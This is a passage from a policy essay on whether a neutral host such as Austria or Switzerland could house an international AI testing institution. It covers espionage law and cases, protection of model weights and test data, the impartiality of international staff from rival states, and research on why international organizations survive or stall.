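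Efforts to change the law have taken years. Parlament Österreich's *3267/A XXVII. GP*, a motion from April 2023, would have extended section 256 to spying on foreign states and international organizations. A justice minister announced a similar plan in 2024, but the governing parties did not agree on it before that year's election. The next government's justice ministry produced a draft in April 2026, and the coalition was still discussing it in August, when the army emailed all its soldiers a warning about Russian espionage (News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026)). The warning concerned 21 suspected agents, according to Vindobona's *Espionage Alert in Vienna* (2026).

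On 11 November 2026 the Austrian government finally presented a bill. It would raise the maximum sentence for spying against Austria to ten years and introduce a sentence of up to five years for spying against the EU or international organizations. It would also make it a crime to recruit an agent or be recruited as one. Parliament still has to approve it, according to ABC News' *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* (2026).

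The bill would close most, though perhaps not all, of the gap for an AI institution. Ministers described the new offence as protecting the organization and did not mention the national delegations that deal with it. Bugging the Chinese mission's offices to learn its position on a training limit might still fall outside the offence.

Criminal law also cannot reach spies with diplomatic immunity. A host can only refuse them visas or expel them. Austria has refused entry visas to diplomats in 63 cases since March 2025 and expelled eight Russian diplomats. Three installations are also gone from the "forest of antennas" on the roof of the Russian embassy, according to News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026). But strict screening conflicts with a host's duty to admit every member's delegates, because an AI engineer from a military laboratory may look like an intelligence officer.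 The host and the institution should agree in advance on how a member can quickly replace someone the host turns away.

### A spy in the host's own service

An institution in Vienna would depend on Austrian counter-intelligence for warnings, but a former Austrian intelligence officer has himself been convicted of spying. In late May 2026 a Vienna court sentenced Egisto Ott, a former chief inspector in the BVT, then Austria's domestic intelligence agency, to four years and one month for abuse of office, espionage and other offences, in a first-instance verdict. Ott's contact was Jan Marsalek, a fugitive former executive of the German payments company Wirecard, according to Földvári (2026), *Kilenc év nyomozás kellett a pandúrból lett osztrák kém elítéléséhez*. The article's headline says the investigation took nine years. In July prosecutors also charged Ott and his former superior Martin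 Weiss with breaching official secrecy (News.at, *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott*, 2026).

Austria replaced the BVT with a new agency, the DSN, in December 2021. By January 2025 the DSN had slightly more than twice as many counter-espionage staff as the BVT had eight years earlier, but it had not yet received all the posts it had requested. The DSN is probably better than the BVT, but an AI institution should still tell the host's police and intelligence officers only what they need to know to protect it.

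### Russian and Chinese spies in Switzerland

Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service wrote in *Switzerland's Security 2023* that the country had one of Europe's highest numbers of Russian intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, partly because of the international organizations it hosts. According to ThePrint, the service's head, Christian Dussey, estimated that year that at least a third of about 220 accredited Russian staff in Geneva and Bern probably worked for Russian intelligence.

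The service's report *Sicherheit Schweiz* (2026) calls Russia the greatest and most acute threat to security, stability and peace. A year earlier the service had named both Russia and China as the main espionage threats (AFP's *Swiss say foreign spying threat high, citing Russia, China* (2025)). According to Swissinfo's *Swiss security situation is worsening, says intelligence chief*, the 2026 report puts the number of suspected Russian officers in the country in the dozens. In 2023 the service judged that Chinese intelligence officers relied more on other cover, such as posing as researchers or business people. This makes them harder to count, and it matters for a laboratory that would hire researchers.

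The Swiss intelligence service worked with Kaspersky for years, and a secret internal report found that highly sensitive information from the service's cyber team had reached Russian intelligence through the company, according to an investigation by the Swiss broadcaster SRF described on Swiss Press Award's *Russia affair* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence service 'largely' plugged data leak holes* (2026) reports that the service had carried out most of the recommendations of a later inquiry by September 2026.

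### The attack in The Hague

Spies also target institutions based in NATO countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is based in The Hague, in the Netherlands. In April 2018 it was examining the nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, in England, and investigating a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Four Russian military intelligence officers flew in on diplomatic passports and parked a hire car at the hotel next door, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network.

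Dutch military intelligence caught them on 13 April and expelled them the same day. It kept their equipment, which showed that one laptop had been in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2016, during a conference on doping in sport. The men also had train tickets to Switzerland, where Dutch officials believed they meant to attack the Spiez laboratory, which analyses samples for the OPCW. The team was therefore willing to work in both a NATO country and a neutral one.

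The Dutch succeeded because they had a capable service and good information, some of it from Britain. Swiss intelligence said it had also taken part, so a neutral host can benefit from such cooperation too. But a host that relies heavily on Western services for warnings will hear more about Russian and Chinese operations than about American ones.

Even Dutch protection has limits, because someone who attacks from another continent is harder to catch than four men in a car park. In September 2023 attackers broke into the network of the International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, and the court concluded that they were after information.

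### Crypto AG and access for one side

Western services spy in neutral cities too. Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance documents in 2013, had earlier worked for the CIA in Geneva under diplomatic cover. Austrian newspapers reported in 2018 that German intelligence had monitored about 2,000 telephone, fax and email connections in Austria between 1999 and 2006, including some at the IAEA.

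The operation at Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines, went further because intelligence services owned the supplier. The CIA and West Germany's BND bought it in 1970 through a structure in Liechtenstein that hid their names. Only a few countries received secure machines. The Germans sold their share to the Americans in 1993 because they feared discovery.

*The Washington Post* reported in 2020 that Iran and Algeria both used Crypto machines while Algeria was mediating between Iran and the United States over the American hostages. American codebreakers could therefore follow what Iran and Algeria told each other, and President Jimmy Carter often asked what they had learned. This did not ruin the mediation, since the hostages came home, but it gave the United States a large, secret advantage in talks that Iran believed were private.

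The Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, which oversees the intelligence service, published its findings on Crypto in November 2020. It found that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation and had later used that knowledge to read foreign messages itself. The delegation considered it lawful for Swiss and American services to use a Swiss company together to gather intelligence abroad. It mainly criticised the intelligence service for not informing successive defence ministers, and it held the government partly responsible for failing to supervise the service.

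The finding about the ministers is the most worrying for an AI institution, because a Swiss or Austrian foreign minister could sincerely promise equal treatment without knowing what the intelligence service had arranged. Rivals should therefore be able to check for themselves. Each could examine the software, take apart randomly chosen machines and watch every repair. This would make tampering harder, but an inspector can still miss a well-hidden flaw, as many of Crypto's customers did.

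### What an AI institution would have to protect

The most widely used scale for rating the security of AI models comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a software flaw, and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop.

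| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
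| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that no one could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years and help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since worked on more detailed requirements. Leading companies have also struggled with attacks by states. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it expressly excluded states that targeted it with new methods or through compromised employees from the threats the new measures were meant to stop.

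The scale measures attackers by their staff and money, which may now understate the danger. Models such as Mythos can do much of a skilled hacker's work, so a small team can attempt more than it could in 2024. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, though American restrictions like those on Mythos could keep the best models from a neutral site.

An AI institution would not need level 5 security for everything it held. The table ranks its likely secrets from least to most sensitive. The levels are rough judgements, since RAND designed the scale for model weights alone.

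| Secret | What a thief would gain | Can the institution limit the damage afterwards? | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Bargaining positions and embarrassing remarks | Largely, because the rivals were in the room anyway | 3 |
| Incident reports | Details of a flaw that others may share | Yes, once developers have repaired the flaw | 3 or 4 |
| Test results | A list of what each model can do and how its safeguards fail | Partly, if developers fix the safeguards | 4 |
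| Dangerous test questions | Hints about weapons, and a way to cheat in later tests | Partly, by writing new questions | 4 |
| Weights of a leading model | The model itself, with safeguards the thief can remove | No | 5 |

Some of these rankings are debatable. A question about making a dangerous virus might do more harm than the weights of a mediocre model. The questions are also harder to contain. Model weights are so large that an institution can slow down their theft by limiting how much data may leave its network. The model in the earlier chip calculation takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could send all of it out in about four and a half hours. At 10 kilobytes per second, which is still some 1,600 English words, it would take more than six years:

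2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 200,000,000 seconds ≈ 6.3 years

The same limit would do little to protect a file of test questions, because someone could send out one megabyte of text in less than two minutes, and an employee could remember the best questions. The limit also would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a small drive, so guards would have to search everyone who left the machine room.

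### Could a small country protect them?

A small host could probably protect meeting notes and most incident reports to a reasonable standard. It would need a competent security team, separate networks for different tasks and careful checks on the loyalties of its staff. Test results and dangerous questions are harder to protect, but the institution could keep them on a few machines with no outside connection and let only a handful of people see them.

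A small host probably could not protect the weights of a leading American or Chinese model if the rival government made stealing them a priority. Switzerland's intelligence service has a few hundred employees, while the most capable attacker RAND describes puts 1,000 people on a single operation. The United States or China could offer help from its own security agencies, but the other would suspect a backdoor, and Crypto AG is the obvious precedent. An institution that needs top-level security will therefore find it harder to stay neutral.

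The two rivals could design the protections together, but both would have to reveal some of what they know about defending computers, which their intelligence services would rather keep secret. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that all sides trust "a tall order" and want governments to start developing it early.

The institution could also hold secrets for less time. A developer might bring its weights for a two-week test and then watch the staff destroy every copy. A thief would have far less time to steal them, but the institution would have nothing left to test if the developer's government stopped cooperating. Founders who want the laboratory to keep working after that would have to keep some weights there and accept that a rival may steal them.

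## Can staff from rival states serve an institution impartially?

The employees who handled an AI institution's secrets would probably include Americans and Chinese, and each government would have some power over its own citizens. International organizations have had this problem since 1919. They usually address it with two promises, one from the staff and one from the member states.

Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff may not "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority. In the same article, member states promise to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff. New employees swear an oath in similar terms. In spring 2026 the UN advised its staff to stay out of the campaign to choose the next Secretary-General, according to Global Issues' *UN Staff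 Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026).

The UN can dismiss an employee who takes orders from home, but Article 100 sets no penalty for the government that gave them.

### "No neutral men"

In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and non-aligned states. Any of the three could have blocked the other two.

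Khrushchev was angry about the Congo, where the UN had sent troops that July. In early September the Congolese president, Joseph Kasavubu, and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, each tried to dismiss the other. Andrew Cordier, an American who was temporarily running the UN operation, closed the airports and the capital's radio station. He said he wanted to prevent violence, but the closures mainly hurt Lumumba, whom Moscow supported, because Kasavubu could still broadcast from across the river in Brazzaville.

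Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld answered him in an Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). He accepted that officials have sympathies and ideals, but asked them to be aware of their own reactions and keep them from influencing what they do, as judges must. He did not think impartial officials had to avoid controversy. If the Security Council gives a vague order and then cannot agree on what it meant, someone still has to carry it out. An official who decides by the UN Charter and the law has acted impartially even if the decision disadvantages one government.

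Hammarskjöld was right that impartiality can't mean having no opinions, since nobody would qualify. The three leaders Khrushchev proposed would not have been impartial, and would often have been unable to act. But Hammarskjöld's standard depends largely on an official's conscience, which a suspicious government cannot inspect. Cordier may sincerely have believed he met it. Hammarskjöld did suggest some outside checks, such as full reports to the member states and advisory committees that included governments with opposing views.

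His argument won in practice. After he died in a plane crash in September 1961, the Soviet Union accepted a single successor, the Burmese diplomat U Thant.

### American loyalty investigations

The United States had put heavy pressure on UN staff several years before Khrushchev did. In 1952 a Senate committee began questioning Americans at the UN about communism, and Hammarskjöld's predecessor, Trygve Lie, dismissed employees who refused to answer. In January 1953 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty checks on all Americans who worked for the UN or applied for jobs there. The original order required a full FBI investigation of internationally recruited staff, according to the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422*.

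A loyalty board had to decide whether there was "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the American government, then send its opinion to the Secretary-General. Under the amended text, in the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), the accused got a hearing and a lawyer, and the board's opinions were advisory. The Secretary-General kept the formal power to decide, but rejecting an adverse opinion would have meant defying the United States, his host and largest contributor.

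Twenty-one Americans challenged their dismissals before the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes. In August 1953 it ruled for eleven of them, awarding money to seven and ordering the UN to reinstate the other four. Hammarskjöld, who had become Secretary-General that April, refused, and the tribunal awarded the four compensation instead, according to a United Nations report on personnel policy (1953). In the same report, he asked for clearer powers to dismiss staff and a general ban on political activity other than voting.

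Hammarskjöld said in Oxford that dismissing someone on a government's suspicion alone would amount to taking instructions from it, and that Washington had come to accept this principle. His treatment of the four Americans suggests that even a strong defender of Article 100 had to choose when to resist.

The United States then argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay the eleven. In 1954 the International Court of Justice decided 9 to 3 that the Assembly could not, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

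The loyalty checks continued for three decades. In *David Ozonoff, Plaintiff, Appellee, v. William P. Berzak, et al., Defendants, Appellants* (1984), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit found that parts of the order violated the free speech rights of people applying to the World Health Organization. Two years later, in *Hinton v. Devine*, district judge Troutman (1986) ruled the programme unconstitutional and barred the government from advising international organizations about any American's loyalty, according to *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*. American employees could at least sue their own government, but Chinese employees of an AI institution would have little hope of winning such a case at home.

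### Staff on loan

Moscow controlled its citizens at the UN mainly through secondment, the loan of a government's employee for a fixed time. Nearly all Soviet staff were seconded and expected to return to a job in Moscow, so their government did not need to give them explicit orders. The UN's founders had concluded in 1945 that officials who depended on their governments "for their future" could not fully put the international interest first. Hammarskjöld thought some seconded experts were useful, but warned against letting short-term staff exceed about a third of the total.

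Secondment did not guarantee loyalty to Moscow either. Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official in the UN secretariat, secretly passed information to the CIA for more than two years before he defected in 1978. The United States was therefore also violating the second half of Article 100.

Vladimir Yakimetz's case shows what can happen when a seconded official breaks with his government. He joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977 on a five-year contract and later moved to a planning office, which extended his contract to December 1983. On 8 February 1983 his superior said he would request another extension for him. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day and resigned from his Soviet posts the day after. In November the UN told him it would not keep him. *The New York Times* quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that Soviet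 consent was essential and "the Soviets refused".

A General Assembly resolution entitled staff with five years of good service to "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent career post. Yakimetz argued that he never received this consideration because UN officials wrongly believed they needed Moscow's permission. The Administrative Tribunal rejected his claim in 1984. A UN committee referred the judgment to the International Court of Justice, which delivered its advisory opinion on 27 May 1987 (*Reading of the Advisory Opinion*, 1987).

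*Decisions and advisory opinions of international tribunals*, in the United Nations Juridical Yearbook (1987), summarises the Court's answers to two questions. The Court unanimously found that the tribunal had considered whether any legal obstacle prevented the UN from keeping Yakimetz. By 11 votes to 3, it also found that the tribunal had made no error about the Charter. In the tribunal's view, extending a secondment needed the government's consent but a new career appointment did not, and the Secretary-General could choose whether to offer Yakimetz a career post.

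The Court's role was only to review the tribunal's legal reasoning, so it did not decide whether the UN had treated Yakimetz fairly. It added that the tribunal could not have ruled on Soviet conduct even with evidence of pressure. So the half of Article 100 that binds governments gave him no remedy.

Three Chinese employees, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, did better in 1990. They wrote Chinese transcripts of UN meetings, under contracts that described them as seconded. In 1989 their department recommended them for career posts. But they had protested against the Chinese government's treatment of student demonstrators, and it agreed to extend their contracts only until the end of the year. They also complained that the Chinese mission made its nationals hand over their salaries.

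The UN let the three employees go, arguing that Chinese delegates had to be able to trust the transcripts. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal, in *Judgement No. 482*, found nothing in the employees' records to justify distrust. It also found that no one had produced documents setting out the terms of a genuine secondment, such as a right to return to a particular job. It therefore ruled that the Secretary-General had breached Article 100 by deferring to Beijing. The tribunal ordered him to give each employee either a career post or three years' salary, a year more than its usual maximum.

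These two cases show the risk of loan contracts for an AI institution, because if an expert is properly on loan, the home government can lawfully end the loan after an unwelcome test result. The charter should at least prevent governments from recalling experts during a test and let experts on loan apply for permanent posts without their government's permission.

The host can also help. When the three Chinese employees lost their jobs, they automatically lost their right to stay in the United States. Switzerland or Austria could promise former staff several years' residence, so that an employee who angered Beijing or Washington would not have to go home at once. This is one of the more useful things a neutral host could offer, though the home government might see it as an invitation to defect.

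### Does nationality affect decisions?

*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, tested Hammarskjöld's comparison with judges statistically, using judges' votes in the cases the Court had decided since 1946. Judges supported their own country about nine times in ten, and also tended to favour countries about as rich as their own. Part of the support for their own countries may come from a rule that lets a country without a judge on the bench appoint one for its case.

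European commissioners promise to take no instructions from any government, and the EU budget provides a test of whether they favour their own countries. In *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider looked at the agriculture commissioners, who controlled the largest part of that budget. They found that a country's share of the whole budget rose by about one percentage point, or 850 million euros a year, when it supplied the commissioner. Commissioners are usually politicians nominated by their own governments, so ordinary staff may well be less biased.

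Paul Novosad and Eric Werker examined sixty years of senior UN appointments in *Who Runs the International System?* (2019). Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries held far more top posts relative to their populations than other countries did. The secretariat's leadership also came disproportionately from countries politically close to the United States. This explains some Soviet and Chinese suspicion, but the study recorded officials' nationalities, not how they behaved in office.

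Recent disputes show more directly how staff behave. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who ran the UN's department for economic and social affairs until 2017, later told Chinese state television that he had ordered a Uyghur activist removed from a UN meeting, which he presented as defending China's interests. In 2022 the United States ordered a Russian employee of the UN secretariat to leave the country as a suspected intelligence officer. In 2018 Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of the police organization Interpol, disappeared on a visit home, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. Whether or not he was guilty, his international office did not protect him from his own government.

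Staff from third countries can also give in to pressure. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported that World Bank employees had changed data so that China ranked 78th instead of 85th in a 2018 survey of business conditions. When the data were changed, the bank's leaders were seeking Chinese support for a capital increase. WilmerHale also said that Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian who was then the bank's chief executive, had pressed for changes, which she denied. An AI testing body that depended on Chinese or American money could face the same temptation, whatever its testers' nationalities.

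### How the IAEA chooses its inspectors

IAEA staff have a duty of impartiality like that of UN staff, and the agency's statute also forbids them to disclose industrial secrets. But governments do not have to rely on these rules alone, because they can refuse individual inspectors.

Under the standard inspection agreement, the agency sends a government each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and rank. The government has thirty days to accept or object. It can withdraw its acceptance later, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board. A later protocol, which not every country applies, treats three months' silence as acceptance.

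A government's right to reject individual inspectors makes inspections easier to accept, since it can exclude anyone it thinks is a spy. But it can also exclude inspectors for their expertise. When Iran withdrew its acceptance of several International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors on 16 September 2023, it removed about a third of the agency's core group there (World Nuclear News, *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*). The agency described them as experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" (IAEA, 2023). Iran said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain (Al-Monitor, *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion*, 2023).

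The director general, Rafael Grossi, called Iran's conduct "unprecedented", but the board took no action that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. The argument over individual inspectors has mattered less since the bombing of June 2025, because Iran has let no inspectors into the damaged sites. Western governments were still demanding access on 19 November 2026, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026).

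An AI charter could limit how many inspectors each member may refuse, but the limit should apply separately to each skill. If a member could refuse any third of a pool of fifteen, and only five of the fifteen knew how to detect hidden training runs, it could refuse exactly those five and leave no one able to do the most important work.

Secondment can discredit an inspectorate, as the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq show. From 1991 the first inspection body, UNSCOM, relied mostly on experts whom governments lent and paid. In early 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had made such accusations for years, and the news ruined what was left of UNSCOM's reputation.

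The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and expressly placed the new body's staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter. Hans Blix, its Swedish head, hired them as UN employees. In early 2003 they reported finding no active weapons programmes, although Washington badly wanted a different answer. The change in staffing was probably not the only reason for their independence, but the case is the best evidence for restricting secondment.

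### A testing team of Americans and Chinese

Suppose an AI institution in Geneva employs American and Chinese experts to test whether a new American model can break into power grids. They choose the tasks, try to get the model to perform them, grade its attempts and write a report. National loyalty could affect each step. American rules on sharing technology with foreign nationals might also stop the Chinese testers from seeing some of the work.

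Testers have one large advantage over Hammarskjöld's officials in the Congo, because others can repeat much of what they do. If a Chinese tester reports that the model broke into a simulated power station, an American colleague can run the same instructions several times to see whether it succeeds again, so a false alarm is fairly easy to expose. A report that the model failed is much harder to check. An American tester who wanted the model to look safe could try less hard, and rerunning his tests would not reveal whether an attack he skipped would have worked.

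The rivals' suspicion of each other can make testing more thorough. Chinese experts have good reason to search hard for dangerous abilities in an American model, as Americans do with a Chinese one. A mixed team can use that bias if it requires every positive finding to be repeatable. An American, a Chinese and a third-country expert could each grade every attempt without seeing the others' marks, with two votes needed to decide the result, so that one biased grader could not settle it alone.

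However, a Chinese expert who spends a month attacking an American model will learn how to defeat its safeguards. The expert will still know this after swearing an oath of confidentiality, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The CIA could also ask an American tester for help, as it asked Shevchenko, who agreed despite his oath.

The IAEA dealt with a similar problem in Libya in 2004, when inspectors had to examine designs for a nuclear bomb. It gave the task to experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons, who would learn little that could help their governments. This is harder to arrange for AI, because the people who would learn least from an American model's weights are the Americans who built the model, and China would not trust them to examine it alone.

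| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams | Each side looks for what the other might hide | Both sides learn secrets that they could take home |
| Third-country staff only | Neither rival's citizens handle the other's model | Few qualified people, many with ties to American companies |
| Divided access | A single disloyal employee can reveal less | Each side must accept results that it cannot fully check |
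| No secondment | Governments cannot recall staff or decide their next job | Governments may stop good experts from applying |

Hiring only third-country staff would not guarantee neutrality, because much of the world's expertise is in American and Chinese companies. A Canadian who had spent ten years at OpenAI would do little to reassure Beijing. An AI institution would also have to ask staff about company shares, which Article 100 does not cover. A tester with stock options in Anthropic has a financial interest in the result even if no government is involved.

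A ban on secondment would be justified for the people who grade results and write the final report, but too strict for the whole institution. Methods change so quickly that the testers need colleagues who have recently worked on leading models, and many Chinese experts work for state universities that would have to release them. Hammarskjöld's limit of about a third is a reasonable starting point, with written terms for every secondment.

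Teams from rival states could test models through a controlled connection that shows them the models' outputs but not the weights. A few permanent employees from third countries could maintain the machines and hold the most dangerous findings, telling the national experts only what they need to reproduce a result. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) had an American director and a Soviet chairman, but it had no secrets to protect. A testing laboratory would, so it would have to assume that an employee will eventually betray it and limit how much any one person can take.

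## Does the seat matter more than membership and voting rules?

An institution with loyal staff can still lose its members or become unable to decide anything. Political scientists have studied hundreds of international organizations and linked whether they last to their size, task, membership and voting rules. None of the studies discussed here measures whether the host country was neutral, so the case for or against a neutral seat depends on smaller comparisons.

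### Which organizations last

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, about half of these within twenty years of their founding. The paper used survival analysis to estimate how each feature of an organization raises or lowers its risk of ceasing to exist in a given year. Each additional member was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower. The risk was about 40 per cent lower for technical and scientific bodies than for economic ones.

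Global organizations also died less often than regional ones (28 per cent compared with 41 per cent). Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimate that European bodies were seven times as likely to die as global ones is less reliable. Her model includes restricted membership as a separate feature, but nearly all regional bodies have it, so the model can't cleanly separate its effect from that of region. "Region" here means where the members are, and she did not record where the organizations had their seats.

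Her list of organizations that survived the First World War allows a rough check on whether the seat mattered. Of 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 31 survived, and she names six technical bodies that lasted especially long. Three of them, which dealt with telegraphs, post and patents, had their offices in neutral Bern. Two were in or near Paris, and the sixth was in Brussels, which German troops occupied although Belgium was permanently neutral. So a technical body did not need a safe neutral seat to survive. Finding out whether Bern helped would require looking up the seats of the 16 organizations that did not survive.

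Survival in these data is also a lower standard than institutional resilience. The commission that managed shipping on the Danube counts as having survived the war. It kept its ships and its name, but the victors removed Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey, half of the powers whose rivalry it was supposed to contain.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, examined fewer organizations in more detail. They took a sample of 150 from the years 1815 to 2014, mostly at random, and added a few prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. Thirty-six had died, and members had replaced another sixteen with new organizations. After 1945, organizations with more than fifty staff had about a ninth of the yearly risk of death of smaller ones. Only four large organizations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization.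 Wars between members had no measurable effect on the risk of death.

However, governments give large staffs to organizations they value, so a big secretariat may be a sign of support rather than a cause of survival. Debre and Dijkstra leave this question open.

They also compared voting rules. Of sixty organizations that could decide by majority, twelve died, at an average age of about fifteen. In one of their models, the risk of death under majority voting, divided by the risk under consensus, depends on the organization's age *t* in years:

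risk ratio = exp(4.96 − 1.93 ln *t*)

The ratio is about 6.4 at five years, 1 at thirteen years and 0.2 at thirty. Majority voting therefore appears to increase the risk for young organizations and reduce it for old ones, perhaps because stable coalitions take years to form. The exact ratios are unreliable because they depend on twelve deaths, but they are a reason to be careful about outvoting a great power in an AI institution's first decade.

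An organization can also survive while achieving nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied seventy economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. She checked whether they still met and whether their members traded as much as the members' wealth and distance from each other would predict. About 52 per cent were alive, 10 per cent were dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies" that kept meeting without making progress. Trade depends on much besides an organization's work, so this is a crude test of success.

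Gray measured one quality of the seat, how pleasant it was to live there. She used the US State Department's hardship pay, which ranged from nothing extra in Brussels to 25 per cent in Jakarta and 50 per cent in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Organizations in harder cities were more likely to be zombies, which she thinks is because good staff avoid those cities. Her measure can't distinguish neutral Vienna from Brussels, so her finding supports choosing a comfortable city, regardless of its politics.

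Armed conflict between members was associated with zombie status in two of Gray's three main models, but never with a higher risk of death. The OSCE's deadlock after 2022 fits this pattern. Founders of an AI institution should probably worry more about paralysis than dissolution, especially since *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815.

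### What happens when a member leaves

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) identifies 488 cases since 1914 in which a state left an organization or the other members suspended it. About four fifths were withdrawals. States were more likely to withdraw when their policies had moved away from those of other members or when their power was declining. They often withdrew to bargain for changes. Governments carried out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that left came back.

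These numbers come mainly from news reports and cover only formal exits. They leave out cases where a government stays but stops paying or blocks appointments, which may do as much damage.

Researchers disagree about whether powerful organizations drive members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no link between an organization's authority and withdrawals, but Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild find that organizations with more authority lose more members. These conflicting results are a reason not to assume that an AI inspectorate with weak powers would keep all its members.

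In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) applied survival analysis to 532 organizations and found that withdrawals did not raise the risk of death on average. The departure of a founding member did raise it, but the departure of an economically powerful member was associated with better survival, apparently because the other members carried out reforms or the powerful state returned. The United States and China would presumably be both founders and the strongest members of an AI institution, so the two findings predict opposite effects if either left. If one of them left for good, the institution might survive but would have lost its main purpose.

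A neutral seat has not prevented groups of states from leaving an organization. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization, which has its headquarters in Vienna, in 2012, and eight more states had followed by 2017.

### Seven organizations since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American withdrawals under Donald Trump put many organizations under pressure at about the same time. The table compares seven of them.

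| Organization | Seat | How it decides | Rival members | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | Vienna, neutral | Consensus | Kept Russia, Ukraine and the United States | Lost its missions in Ukraine and had no annual budget for four years |
| IAEA | Vienna, neutral | Majority on a 35-member board | Kept Russia, Ukraine, the United States and China | Continued, including at a nuclear plant in the war zone |
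| CERN | Near Geneva, neutral | Vote of its member states | Ended cooperation with Russia, which was not a member | Continued without most Russian institutes |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Geneva, neutral | Usually consensus, but votes are possible | Lost the United States | Continued with less money and fewer staff |
| OPCW (chemical weapons) | The Hague, in a NATO country | Two thirds on important matters | Kept Russia and Ukraine | Continued |
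| Council of Europe | Strasbourg, in a NATO country | Two thirds for expulsion | Expelled Russia | Continued without Russia |
| UN Security Council | New York, in a rival's country | Veto for five permanent members | Kept all five | Could not act against the invasion |

The two Vienna organizations are the most useful pair to compare because they share a host. On 3 March 2022 the IAEA's board voted 26 to 2, with Russia and China against, to deplore Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites. Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant the next day, but Russia stayed in the agency and later let its experts into the plant. Director General Rafael Grossi led them there on 1 September 2022, and a small rotating team remained for more than three years. In October 2025 the agency arranged a local ceasefire so that technicians could repair the plant's power lines.

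Neither side could end this work by objecting to a mandate in Vienna, as Russia had done with the OSCE's monitors. But the experts still needed permission from both armies to reach the plant, and in December 2024 a drone hit one of the agency's cars near the front line. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had its own reasons for wanting experts there. It blamed Ukraine for shelling the plant, and a nuclear accident would have harmed Russian territory too.

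Russia has also stayed in the OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons and has its seat in a NATO country. It remained a member after other members voted it off the executive council for the first time in November 2023. It also remained after the organization's laboratories confirmed a year later that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained CS, a riot control gas that the treaty bans in warfare.

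The Council of Europe, which promotes human rights and democracy, has a similar location and majority rule but expelled Russia on 16 March 2022. Its statute allows expulsion, whereas the chemical weapons treaty lets members suspend a state's rights but not remove it. The difference in purpose probably matters more, because governments want a potential violator of an arms control treaty to stay bound by it, while a community based on shared values loses credibility by keeping a member that has invaded another. After the expulsion, the Council finished a treaty on AI and human rights, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September 2024. Russia's absence may have made agreement easier, but it also means the treaty does not bind Russia.

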